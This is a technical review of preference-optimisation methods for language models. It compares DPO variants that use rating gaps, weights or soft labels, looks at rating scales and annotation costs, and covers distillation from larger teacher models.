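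The table gives results, in percent, for the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models, in that order. The win rates over ordinary DPO are based on scores from UltraRM, a reward model from the UltraFeedback team.

| Loss | Win rate over DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | – | 12.7 / 10.4 | 75.5 / 71.6 |
| Offset of 1 for every pair | 55 / 55 | 12.1 / 11.1 | 76.2 / 71.4 |
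| Rating gap as offset | 63 / 59 | 11.9 / 11.2 | 77.1 / 73.7 |
| Rating gap as weight | 54 / 52 | 11.4 / 11.0 | 76.9 / 73.0 |
| Comparisons between randomly chosen pairs | 64 / 63 | 14.7 / 14.6 | 78.7 / 76.3 |

Using the rating gap as the offset worked better than using a constant on two of the three measures, which suggests that the gap contributed useful information. On the third, AlpacaEval 2, it made little difference and left the 3-billion-parameter model slightly below ordinary DPO. UltraRM may also favour models that fit UltraFeedback's ratings.

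Comparisons between pairs did best. They contained no more information than the offsets, because Chittepu and colleagues simulated them from the same ratings. But this method had twice as many training examples as the others, with 120,000 comparisons drawn from about 60,000 pairs.

A smaller experiment suggests that the extra training matters. With 7,500 pairs and the 3-billion-parameter model, using the rating gap as an offset beat DPO 60 per cent of the time. Training on the same number of comparisons between pairs beat it 57 per cent of the time, and training on four times as many beat it 77 per cent of the time. The other methods did not get this additional training. The offset won 63 per cent with the full dataset, so it did not help more with fewer pairs, contrary to what Amini and colleagues' result would suggest.

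The way Chittepu and colleagues sampled the comparisons also affected the results. Random sampling includes strong preferences more often, which partly has the effect of giving them more weight. When they gave every pair equal representation instead, the 3-billion-parameter model became more accurate on close pairs but less accurate on clear ones. It ranked 79 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, up from 71 per cent, but its win rate over DPO fell from 64 to 57 per cent.

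### Fixed margins in a model with 0.5 billion parameters

Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, tested margins on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They compared eight losses after three passes over the training data. Their most successful loss, APO-hinge-zero, pushes each response separately until its implicit reward reaches a fixed level:

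loss = max(0, 1 − r̂(x, y_w)) + max(0, 1 + r̂(x, y_l))

The table gives win rates against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 AlpacaEval prompts.

| Loss | Win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| APO-hinge-zero | 36.02 | 17.07 |
| AOT (compares distributions of rewards) | 35.92 | 14.96 |
| DPO with a hinge | 34.60 | 16.37 |
| DPO | 34.41 | 15.02 |
| APO-hinge-zero with a smooth cutoff | 34.10 | 12.67 |
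| APO-zero | 34.02 | 15.68 |
| No preference training | 32.92 | 16.39 |
| EXO | 31.22 | 13.15 |
| Margin-sigmoid | 31.11 | 13.91 |

These margins contain no new feedback. The labels are binary and the margin is the same for every pair, so the experiment tests only the shape of the loss.

The differences are also small. APO-hinge-zero beat the original model by 3.1 points and DPO by 1.6, but each win rate has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. If the errors were independent, the difference between two win rates would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. Using the same prompts for every model may reduce that figure, but APO-hinge-zero was also the best of eight losses, which makes it more likely that its lead was partly luck. Yao and colleagues say limited tuning may have disadvantaged some methods.

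Their explanation does not fit their observations well. They attribute the gain to the hinge, which should stop training on easy pairs and focus it on hard ones. But they also found that the small model rarely reached the margin at the β they used, so most pairs kept contributing throughout training. While both terms are active, the loss is 2 − M and pushes every pair equally hard, whereas DPO pushes less as the margin grows. The hinge may therefore have given easy pairs more influence than they have in DPO.

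### Weights from ratings and from a small annotator

Nath and colleagues use ratings to weight three separate terms:

loss = −a log π(y_w|x) − b log σ(r_w − r_l) − c log(1 − π(y_l|x))

The first term imitates the chosen response, the middle one contrasts the two responses, and the last suppresses the rejected response. The rewards r_w and r_l come from the trained model's own probabilities, without a reference model. On UltraFeedback's ten-point scale, Diverse Preference Learning (DPL) counts ratings of at least 7 as acceptable and ratings below 4 as unacceptable, which gives weights such as these:

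| Ratings | Imitate (a) | Contrast (b) | Suppress (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 and 5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 9 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

DPL thus treats ratings of 9 and 8 differently from ratings of 3 and 2, although the gap is the same. MixDPO would train the model to imitate the chosen response in both cases.

On Phi-3-Mini, the better version of DPL won 16.2 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 14.0 for KTO and 11.2 for ORPO, a method that combines imitation with a similar contrast. Nath and colleagues did not compare DPL with DPO. Their main experiments also lack a version with constant weights, so the gain could come from the extra suppression term rather than the ratings.

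Weights can also come from a model. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained annotators with 125 million and 0.5 billion parameters on 30 per cent of a human-labelled dataset. Each annotator then scored the remaining pairs for a larger student. If the preferred response scores s_w and the other s_l, the pair's weight is

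w = 2σ(s_w − s_l) − 1

Equal scores give a weight of 0, a difference of 1 gives 0.46 and a difference of 3 gives 0.91. The annotator learned from binary labels, so it could estimate the strength of a preference only by pooling similar pairs. Whitfill and Slocum make the same point about offsets from a reward model trained on binary labels.

Confidence weighting scored 70.3 per cent with human labels for only 20 per cent of the data, while DPO scored 69.7 per cent with all the human labels. The score is the share of prompts for which a separate reward model rated the student's response higher than one from the student's SFT version. Afzali and colleagues ran each setting once, so the 0.6-point lead shows at most that the methods performed similarly.

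A more direct test changed the weights but kept the annotator the same. In Qwen models, weights between 0.5 and 1 gave an average score of 69.4 per cent, compared with 72.7 per cent for weights between 0 and 1. Giving uncertain pairs almost no weight therefore seems to help. This could be because the preferences in those pairs are slight or because the annotator mislabels them more often.

### Training on willingness to pay

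To get round their impossibility theorem, Whitfill and Slocum had five annotators state how much they would pay to replace one response with another, across more than 25,000 pairs. The annotators reported that this took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing alone. Cardinal DPO (CDPO) fits the implicit margin to the stated value v, adjusted for how widely each annotator's values vary:

loss = (M − v)²

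Like MMPO, this loss has a finite best margin, but it gives large gaps much more influence. One pair in the dataset has a value of 6.34, because one response lists common data structures and the other contains only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". Another pair has a value of 0.13, because one response explains the nuclear family somewhat more formally than the other. At the start of training, CDPO weights the first pair 49 times as heavily as the second. The ratio would be about 15 with soft labels whose logits were 6.34 and 0.13, and 1 with ordinary DPO.

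In the simplified test, CDPO favoured the annotator's preferred model 90 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for DPO. Whitfill and Slocum then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on simulated labels from a reward model. CDPO achieved a 50 per cent higher mean reward than DPO, and its advantage was greatest on pairs with wide gaps. This shows that the loss can use accurate values, but the same reward model supplied the labels and scored the results.

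Human labels produced smaller gains. The model favoured the preferred response in 51.6 per cent of held-out pairs with CDPO and 51.1 per cent with DPO. Weighting each pair by its stated value raised these figures to 56.7 and 52.8 per cent. CDPO did worse than DPO on differences of style (55.6 against 66.7 per cent), which is consistent with giving priority to more important improvements. On Arena-Hard, CDPO's win rate was 5.9 per cent, against 3.8 per cent for DPO.

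CDPO changes both the label and the loss, and the main experiments compare it only with DPO. A comparison with IPO, which sets the same target for every pair, would show how much of the gain comes from the stated values.

The next table compares the inputs and results of these methods.

| Method | Source of the gap | Change to the loss | Model size | Result against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMPO (Kim and colleagues) | GPT-4 ratings or Reddit votes | Soft target | 2B, 7B, 8B | +0.01 to +0.74 on MT-bench |
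| DPO with an offset (Amini and colleagues) | Reward differences or human ratings | Required margin | Various, including 6B | Better, especially with few pairs |
| Rating offset (Chittepu and colleagues) | UltraFeedback ratings | Required margin | 3B, 8B | Win rates of 63% and 59% |
| Comparisons between pairs (Chittepu and colleagues) | Simulated from the same ratings | Required margin | 3B, 8B | Win rates of 64% and 63% |
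| DPL (Nath and colleagues) | GPT-4 ratings | Weights on three terms | 3.8B | Not compared |
| Confidence weighting (Afzali and colleagues) | Small annotator model | Weight | 1.3B to 14B | −1.6 to +11.5 points against human labels |
| CDPO (Whitfill and Slocum) | Willingness to pay | Squared error | 7B | +2.1 points on Arena-Hard |
| APO-hinge-zero (Yao and colleagues) | None | Fixed hinge | 0.5B | +1.6 points on AlpacaEval |

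### When the scores are miscalibrated

Annotators can agree about which response is better but disagree about how much better it is. If one annotator rates two responses 9 and 5 and another rates them 7 and 5, MMPO with γ = 1.1 sets target margins of 4.4 and 2.2. Dividing each gap by the spread of that annotator's scores, as Whitfill and Slocum do, corrects for someone who uses only a narrow part of the scale, but not for someone who misjudges which gaps are large.

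Another problem with Reddit votes is that the gap between two replies depends on how many people vote. MMPO gives the same label to a pair with 142 and 140 votes as to a pair with 3 votes and 1, because both gaps are two votes.

MMPO's labels do not directly measure how many people prefer a response either. For a one-point gap in UltraFeedback, the tuned values of γ give a label of 0.90 for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 0.75 for the 7-billion-parameter one. The share of people who prefer the response cannot depend on which model is being trained, so at most one of these labels is right. Kim and colleagues chose γ for its validation accuracy, so γ is partly a setting for how strongly to train on close pairs.

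The choice of loss affects how much a bad score can distort training. If an annotator greatly exaggerates the gap between two responses, the soft label approaches 1 and the pair has about the same effect as in ordinary DPO. With squared error or an uncapped weight, a few exaggerated scores could dominate training. Comparisons between pairs avoid numerical scales, and Chittepu and colleagues cite research in which choosing the best and worst items gave more reliable results than rating them. But the comparisons in their experiments did not come from people, so it is unclear how consistently annotators could make them.

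### Do smaller models gain more?

Chittepu and colleagues come closest to comparing model sizes under a fixed recipe, with the same data, learning rate and β for both. Using the rating gap as an offset did not consistently help the smaller model more. The 3-billion-parameter model had the higher win rate over DPO, 63 per cent against 59 for the larger model. But the offset added 1.6 points to its RewardBench score, against 2.1 for the larger model, and on AlpacaEval 2 only the larger model improved.

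Afzali and colleagues find larger gains for smaller students. The next table averages the score differences across two model families and two datasets, one of dialogues and one of summaries. Tao and Li's earlier method also trains the student on a small annotator's labels but weights every pair equally.

| Student size | Gain over DPO on human labels | Gain over the unweighted method |
|---|---|---|
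| 1.3B and 1.5B | 5.7 points | 8.0 points |
| 2.7B and 3B | 6.7 points | 6.5 points |
| 6.7B and 7B | 4.8 points | 5.0 points |
| 13B and 14B | 1.9 points | 2.0 points |

This pattern would fit the idea that small models benefit more from weights showing which preferences matter. But neither column isolates the effect of the weights, because the two methods also train their annotators differently. On the dialogues, the unweighted method's 125-million-parameter annotator agreed with human labels only 52 per cent of the time, against 64 per cent for the annotator that supplied the weights. Better labels could therefore explain much of the gain, particularly if wrong labels harm smaller students more. Afzali and colleagues also point out that larger students start from stronger SFT models, which leaves them less room to improve.

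## Binary, three-point and five-point rating scales compared

A finer rating scale can change what a model learns even when the loss ignores how far apart two ratings are, because responses that tie on a coarse scale may differ on a finer one. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested three scales with ordinary DPO. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. A 7-billion-parameter model without safety filtering wrote the answers, some from an assigned viewpoint, such as that of an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy. Each participant rated five answers for toxicity and four other qualities, which gave 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers, about three per answer.

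Participants rated how far they agreed that an answer was toxic, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Ali and colleagues then made a three-point version of these ratings, which merges the two levels of agreement and the two levels of disagreement, and a binary version, which also drops every neutral rating. They trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on each version, using DPO and LoRA, and GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' new answers from 0 to 1.

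| Scale | Average change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Five points | −0.242 |
| Three points | −0.225 |
| Binary | −0.198 |

The five-point scale reduced toxicity by 22 per cent more than the binary one (p = 0.0141). Its lead over the three-point scale is less certain. The paper calls that lead marginal but reports almost the same p-value (0.0140) for a difference less than half as large, so one of the figures may be a misprint.

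### Finer ratings or more pairs

Ali and colleagues build each preference pair by labelling the answer that participants rated better as chosen and the one rated worse as rejected. They do not explain in the supplement how they matched answers or treated ties, but DPO cannot learn a preference from a tie. Merging rating levels can make two differently rated answers tie but cannot reverse their order, so the scale affects training only by changing which pairs exist.

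| Toxicity ratings of the two answers | Five points | Three points | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree, strongly agree | Pair | Pair | Pair |
| Disagree, neutral | Pair | Pair | Lost |
| Agree, strongly agree | Pair | Tie | Tie |
| Usable share of random matches | 80% | 64% | 32% |

The last row assumes that all five ratings are equally common, which gives the binary version fewer than half as many pairs as the five-point version. The five-point version's whole advantage could therefore come from having more training data. A fairer test would train on a random subset of the five-point pairs, equal in number to the binary ones. The extra pairs still benefit a developer who already has five-point ratings, because they require no further data collection.

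The experiment does not show what would have happened if participants had given binary ratings from the start. They would have had to call the answers they rated neutral either toxic or not toxic, and those answers would have stayed in the data. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that converting ratings may not preserve their meaning, and recommend collecting ratings on each scale directly.

The use of GPT-4o-mini as the judge adds some doubt. Two experts checked 50 answers and agreed with it about 85 per cent of the time, but that sample is too small to rule out a bias, such as a preference for evasive answers, as small as the 0.044 difference between the five-point and binary scales. All seven models were also "uncensored" versions, so they had more room to become less toxic than ordinary chat models.

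### Do small models gain more?

Four of the seven models have 1 or 3 billion parameters, but the paper reports the toxicity results only as averages and refers readers to a code repository for the breakdown. The averages don't show whether the five-point scale's lead comes from the small models or the larger ones. If every model had equal weight, the average lead of 0.044 could come from a lead of 0.077 in the four small models and none in the others, or from a lead of 0.103 in the three larger models and none in the small ones.

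The supplement gives each model's accuracy on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This measures side effects of the training, not its success in reducing toxicity. The table shows accuracy as a percentage.

| Model | Before DPO | Five points | Three points | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1B | 40.5 | 40.0 | 41.2 | 40.4 |
| Guanaco, 3B | 23.6 | 23.7 | 23.1 | 23.8 |
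| WizardVicuna, 3B | 24.8 | 26.0 | 23.1 | 22.2 |
| Deep-Reasoning Llama-3.2, 3B | 52.9 | 52.3 | 52.3 | 51.0 |
| Wizard-Vicuna, 7B | 31.5 | 29.7 | 31.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3, 8B | 56.9 | 56.4 | 55.3 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 56.9 | 59.4 | 58.9 | 56.3 |

The five-point scale did better than the binary one for three models and worse for four, with no trend by size. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and two of the 3-billion-parameter models did no better than guessing. These figures give no reason to choose a different scale for a small model.

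### Combining several people's ratings

Raters disagreed on about 85 per cent of the answers, so Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement, all with five-point ratings. The number of training ratings in the last row is an estimate based on the rate of disagreement.

| Method | Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
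| Average, rounded to the nearest level | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote (the most common rating) | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | About 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53 per cent more than majority vote. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well, with no more training examples than majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal that developers should preserve, but averaging, like majority vote, removes that disagreement.

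A more likely problem is that majority vote works badly on a five-point scale. If three people rate an answer 1, 2 and 5, no rating has a majority and the method picks one at random. If ratings were evenly spread, this would happen to 48 per cent of answers, which could explain why majority vote did little better than using one person's rating. Three people choosing between two options always produce a majority, so the result may not apply to binary labels.

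The first row of this table is also the five-point result from the first experiment. If those training runs happened to go well, both comparisons would exaggerate the benefit.

Several binary votes can together act as a finer label. Suppose three people compare responses A and B, and two prefer A. If the developer keeps each vote as a separate training pair, the total DPO loss is

−2 log σ(M) − log σ(−M)

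where M is again the implicit margin. This is three times the loss for a soft label of 2/3, and it is lowest at M = ln 2, or about 0.69. Majority vote would instead give A a label of 1, as if all three people had preferred it. Four votes can split in five ways, so they distinguish as many levels as a five-point scale. On average, the share of votes also equals the share of the population that prefers A, as the theory of Liu and colleagues requires.

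Some annotators are more reliable than others. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how often each annotator mistakes one label for another, and uses these error rates to infer the most probable preference for each pair. The method then trains on that preference alone, although its estimated probability could serve as a soft label.

Such a method could also misclassify a consistent minority view as carelessness. In Ali and colleagues' data, men had 18 per cent lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating.

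### How consistently people rate and compare

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether comparing two German-to-English translations is easier than rating one. Sixteen people rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, and 14 others compared the same translations in pairs, with the option of no preference. The first four rows of the table give Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect.

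| Measure | Five-point ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Same, adjusted for how each person uses the scale | 0.28 | – |
| Same, most consistent people only | 0.51 (8 people) | 0.39 (5 people) |
| Agreement with one's own earlier answer | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Ease of the task, from 1 to 10 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Translation quality after training (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

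People found comparisons slightly easier than ratings and were more consistent with themselves when making them, though the difference in consistency was not statistically significant. Ratings still produced better translations, measured by BLEU, an automatic score of overlap with a human translation. Ratings also scored higher in simulations without human error, at 28.2 against 27.8 for comparisons. The advantage therefore probably came more from the information in the ratings, or from the loss used to learn from them, than from how reliably people gave them. The models were recurrent translation networks trained by reinforcement learning, so the result may not apply to DPO.

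Neither pairwise comparison nor individual grading is more consistent in every task. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) cites several studies in which people agreed more when they compared two search results than when they graded each one.

The format can also change which response people appear to prefer. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had one group rate answers from 1 to 7 and another compare the same answers in 500 pairs. After they combined three people's judgements in each format, the ratings and comparisons gave the same result for only 40.6 per cent of pairs.

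Most mismatches were mild. In 45 per cent of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a preference, while in 14 per cent they produced opposite preferences. If a tie against a preference counts as half a match, the formats agreed 63 per cent of the time. By the same scoring, one person's comparisons agreed with the combined comparisons of three others 62.7 per cent of the time. Much of the inconsistency could therefore be ordinary disagreement between people, although combined judgements should agree more often than one person's do.

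A rating scale with more levels does not necessarily produce fewer ties. The seven-point ratings tied for 41 per cent of pairs, whereas people who compared the answers directly judged 31 per cent equal. About 80 per cent of the ratings were above the midpoint, so raters made little use of the lower half of the scale.

Ali and colleagues cite research on central tendency, the habit of avoiding the ends of a scale. Bansal and colleagues' human raters often gave the top score, whereas GPT-3.5 mostly gave 5 or 6 and rarely 7. Both habits reduce the number of levels in use. If all raters choose only the middle three points of a five-point scale, it is no finer than a three-point one.

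The evaluation format also affects which kind of feedback appears to work better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. When people judged the picks by comparison, the win rate rose by 11.2 points with the comparison-trained reward model and 5.3 points with the rating-trained one. When people rated the picks, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. A study that uses only one evaluation format, as Ali and colleagues did with toxicity scores, may therefore favour one kind of feedback.

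### Time and cost

Annotators spend most of their time reading. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long responses, and 455 seconds, only 9 per cent longer, when they also marked good and bad passages. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators reported a similar increase in time when they also stated how much they would pay. Neither study timed binary against five-point ratings, but choosing among five options instead of two probably takes little extra time.

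Ali and colleagues paid participants about $6,000 in total, or roughly $1.10 for each answer a person read and 22 cents for each rating. Asking a person for several ratings of the same answer lowers the cost per rating, because they read the answer only once.

Ratings also become cheaper than comparisons as the number of responses per prompt grows. Five responses need five ratings but ten pairwise comparisons. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5 and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, each run with the responses in both orders. At those prices, rating five responses costs about 3 cents and comparing every pair costs about 13 cents.

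### Spending 100 hours of annotation

Suppose a developer has 100 hours of annotators' time and can collect either binary labels or five-level ones, from "much worse" through "about equal" to "much better". Assume that annotators perceive the true quality gap plus a random error with a logistic distribution, which makes the binary labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. Assume also that they use all the levels equally often when two responses are equally good. With k levels, the Fisher information that one label gives about the gap between two such responses is

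(1 − 1/k²) / 3

For a close pair, the information provided is 0.25 for a binary label and 0.32 for a five-level label. Even an infinitely fine scale could not exceed 0.333, so a binary label provides three-quarters of the maximum. When the gap is 3, a binary label provides only 0.045 and a five-level label 0.140, because the finer label still records whether the better response won narrowly or easily.

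The next table uses the measured time of 419 seconds for a binary choice and assumed times that are 9 or 50 per cent longer for a five-level label.

| | Binary | Five levels, 9% slower | Five levels, 50% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs labelled | 859 | 791 | 573 |
| Total information if every gap is 0 | 215 | 253 | 183 |
| Total information if every gap is 3 | 39 | 111 | 80 |

For close pairs, a five-point scale is the better use of annotation time unless each rating takes more than 28 per cent longer. For pairs with a gap of 3, it is better unless each rating takes about three times as long. The advantage would shrink if annotators avoided some of the levels.

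The developer gets the full benefit of five levels only if the loss function uses them. Ordinary DPO would have to drop the pairs labelled "about equal". If all the responses were equally good, that would remove a fifth of the 791 pairs, leaving 633, compared with 859 with binary labels.

A third option is to collect several binary labels for each pair. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) describes the same choice for ordinary classification, where 12,000 labels can cover either 12,000 examples once or 4,000 examples three times each. In the preference example, taking the majority vote of three people would lower the error rate from 21 per cent to 11 per cent, but the 859 labels would then cover only 286 pairs. The majority votes would provide about 140 bits of information about which response is better, compared with 222 bits from 859 single labels.

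Other studies mostly favour spreading the labelling budget over more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found an advantage for this in all 15 budget settings it tested on emotion labels, and the advantage was significant in 14. A second additional label on the same item improved predictions only a third to two-fifths as much as the first. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise got more stable system rankings when people rated each document once than when they rated half as many documents twice.

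*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) instead recommends more ratings per item. It aims to establish whether a measured difference is statistically significant when raters vary. A model in training, however, can average out errors across similar pairs, so a developer could label most pairs once and have several people label a small sample to estimate the error rate and check what they mean by "slightly better".

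## Richer preference signals from a larger teacher model

A larger teacher model can annotate responses in far more detail than a person can, at little extra cost. When it processes a response, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every position. It can also score many responses to one prompt, and a developer can use those scores to calculate how likely each ranking is.

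Using this detail requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide. A developer who has only the teacher's text output can still ask it for scores. Koutcheme, Dainese and Hellas, in *Reinforcement Learning for Programming Feedback*, had GPT-4o-mini mark explanations of beginners' programming errors on seven yes-or-no criteria, then combined the marks into a weighted score between 0 and 1. They trained student models with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters and report significant improvements in both, but they used DPO, which kept only the order of the scores.

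A student model can gain from a teacher either because the feedback is more detailed or because the teacher knows more than whoever supplied the original labels. Most experiments change both at once.

### Token-level advantages from two teachers

*Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (2025) notes that alignment methods often help small models less than large ones, probably because of small models' limited capacity. Its method, ADPA, uses two versions of a larger model, one from before DPO training (the reference teacher) and one from after it (the aligned teacher).

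Write π_T for the aligned teacher, π_R for its reference, and s_t for the prompt plus the first t − 1 tokens of the response. The teacher's implicit reward for a whole response is a sum over tokens:

β log( π_T(y|x) / π_R(y|x) ) = sum over t of β log( π_T(y_t|s_t) / π_R(y_t|s_t) )

Each term is the advantage of one token, A(s_t, y_t), which in reinforcement learning measures how much better an action is than the typical action in the same state. DPO's exact solution also applies token by token. If Q(s, a) is the value of writing token a and continuing as well as possible, the best policy is π_R(a|s) · exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β), where V(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. For a teacher π_T that matches this policy, taking logarithms gives β log(π_T/π_R) = Q − V, which is the advantage. A real teacher only approximates this policy, so its advantages are approximate too.

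Suppose a student answering the Moon question has written "The Moon" so far. If the next word is "turns", it leads towards the right answer, while "does" leads towards "does not rotate". The table uses invented probabilities for three possible next tokens, with β = 1.

| Next token | Reference teacher | Aligned teacher | Advantage | Student | Push on the student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
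| turns | 15% | 40% | 0.98 | 20% | +0.26 |
| does | 25% | 10% | −0.92 | 50% | −0.30 |
| is | 60% | 50% | −0.18 | 30% | +0.04 |

The aligned teacher gives "is" the highest probability, but only because the word is common in this position. Dividing by the reference probability removes that effect and shows that preference training favoured "turns". The push in the last column is the student's probability for the token multiplied by the difference between the token's advantage and the student's average advantage of −0.32. The probability of "is" therefore rises slightly, because its advantage is negative but still above that average.

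The student minimises

loss = −log π(y_w|x) − γ · sum over t and a of π(a|s_t) · A(s_t, a)

The first term is ordinary SFT on the chosen response. The second, weighted by γ, raises the student's average advantage at each position of a response that the student generated before this stage. Since the sum covers the whole vocabulary, the student also learns about tokens it did not generate.

Used alone, the advantage term could favour a very unlikely token, because it is highest when the student puts all its probability on the token with the highest advantage. If DPO raised a token's probability in the teacher from 0.001 to 0.01 per cent, its advantage would be 2.3, more than twice that of "turns". The SFT term limits this risk, and a token that the student rarely writes receives only a small push.

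ADPA can follow a simpler stage, dual-constrained knowledge distillation (DCKD). Knowledge distillation trains a student to match a teacher's probabilities. DCKD does this along both the chosen and the rejected response, with a KL divergence for each. Along a rejected response, the student learns how the aligned teacher would continue from each point, rather than learning to write the response itself. After "The Moon does not", for example, the teacher might continue with "appear to rotate".

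The experiments compared the new methods with DPO, other preference methods and conventional distillation, using students with 0.5, 1, 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. ADPA did best, particularly after DCKD. However, the AlpacaEval comparisons used ADPA's own answers as the baseline, so ADPA scores 50 per cent by construction. A score of 40 per cent means that a method lost to ADPA by 60 to 40, but it does not show how good either set of answers is.

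One ablation removed the reference teacher and kept the aligned one, and the student did worse. The student still received a number for every token, so the result supports separating preferences from common wording more than it supports finer feedback. Another comparison kept both teachers and made the reward coarser, but it also replaced ADPA's offline training with PPO, so some of ADPA's advantage here could come from the change of algorithm.

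### A distribution over rankings

*Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents preference-aligned distillation (PAD), which compares whole responses instead of tokens. PAD therefore works even when the teacher and student split text into different tokens.

The student first writes four responses to each prompt, with a sampling temperature of 0.8 to make them varied. The teacher and the student then each score every response by its average log probability per token:

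r(y) = (1/|y|) · log π(y|x)

A likely response is not always a good one. "Pros and cons" is a more common phrase than "cons and pros", so a model scores it higher although the meaning is the same. PAD corrects the teacher's score by presenting all the responses as options in a multiple-choice question and recording the probability that the teacher selects each one, p_sel. The calibrated score is

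r̂(y) = (1 − α) · r(y) + α · log p_sel(y)

Gu and colleagues set α to 0.8, so most of the score comes from the teacher's choice.

The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, turns these scores into probabilities. It picks the best response with a probability proportional to exp(βr̂), picks the next best from those that remain in the same way, and continues until one is left. Suppose the teacher's calibrated scores for the three Moon responses are −0.7 for A (the correct explanation), −0.8 for C ("Because of tidal locking") and −1.0 for B (the false one). With β = 10, the value used for PAD, their relative weights are e³, e² and 1, or about 20.1, 7.4 and 1. The probability of A, then C, then B is

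20.1/28.5 × 7.4/8.4 = 0.62

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, C, B | 62.1% |
| C, A, B | 24.7% |
| A, B, C | 8.4% |
| B, A, C | 2.6% |
| C, B, A | 1.2% |
| B, C, A | 0.9% |

The student's scores give a second distribution over the same rankings. PAD trains the student to reduce the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, which is

½ KL(teacher ‖ average) + ½ KL(student ‖ average)

where "average" is the mean of the two distributions. If the student considered all six rankings equally likely, the loss would be about 0.19. It falls to zero when the distributions match. A simpler version of PAD takes only the teacher's top ranking and trains the student to make it as likely as possible, which in this example would treat A, C, B as certain.

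The distribution holds less extra information than six independent probabilities would, because all six follow from two score gaps. A developer could use the same gaps to set soft labels for three pairs: 73 per cent for A over C, 88 per cent for C over B and 95 per cent for A over B. With β = 10 and α = 0.8, the targets are also much sharper than the teacher's selection probabilities, because the ratio between two of those probabilities is raised to the eighth power. If the teacher selects one response 60 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, the first is treated as 256 times as likely to rank higher, ignoring the small contribution from average log probability. The distribution therefore differs from a single ranking mainly when responses have similar scores.

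### Finer feedback or a better teacher

PAD's experiments can separate the two explanations because Gu and colleagues gave DPO the same teacher and the same student-written responses. For each prompt, they trained DPO on the responses with the teacher's highest and lowest multiple-choice scores. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and Llama-3.1-70B judged the results. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.

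| Teacher | Student | Before training | DPO | PAD, one ranking | PAD, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | Gemma 2, 2B | 39.5 | 43.8 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | Gemma 2, 2B | 39.5 | 51.9 | 53.3 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Llama 3.2, 3B | 27.8 | 31.4 | 32.7 | 33.6 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | Llama 3.2, 3B | 27.8 | 49.4 | 50.5 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 9.4 | 16.7 | 18.8 | 20.6 |

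Within each row, the teacher is fixed. Replacing one ranking with a distribution added 0.9 to 3.5 points. This is the closest test of finer feedback, although the loss function also changed. The full difference between DPO and PAD was 2.2 to 5.9 points, but DPO used only two of the four responses and, unlike PAD, needed a reference model. Gu and colleagues say that splitting the four responses into more pairs did not help DPO significantly in preliminary tests. Different rejected responses might have helped, since Cai and colleagues found that, on code tasks, smaller models' mistakes worked better than the student's own.

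Changing the teacher had a larger effect than using finer labels. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma student, moving from a 9- to a 27-billion-parameter teacher raised DPO's score by 8.2 points and PAD's by 6.3. Binary labels from the larger teacher (51.9 per cent) outperformed a full distribution from the smaller one (49.6 per cent). For the Llama student, replacing the Llama teacher with a Gemma model of similar size added about 18 points with either method. A developer with a limited budget should probably look for a better teacher before trying finer labels.

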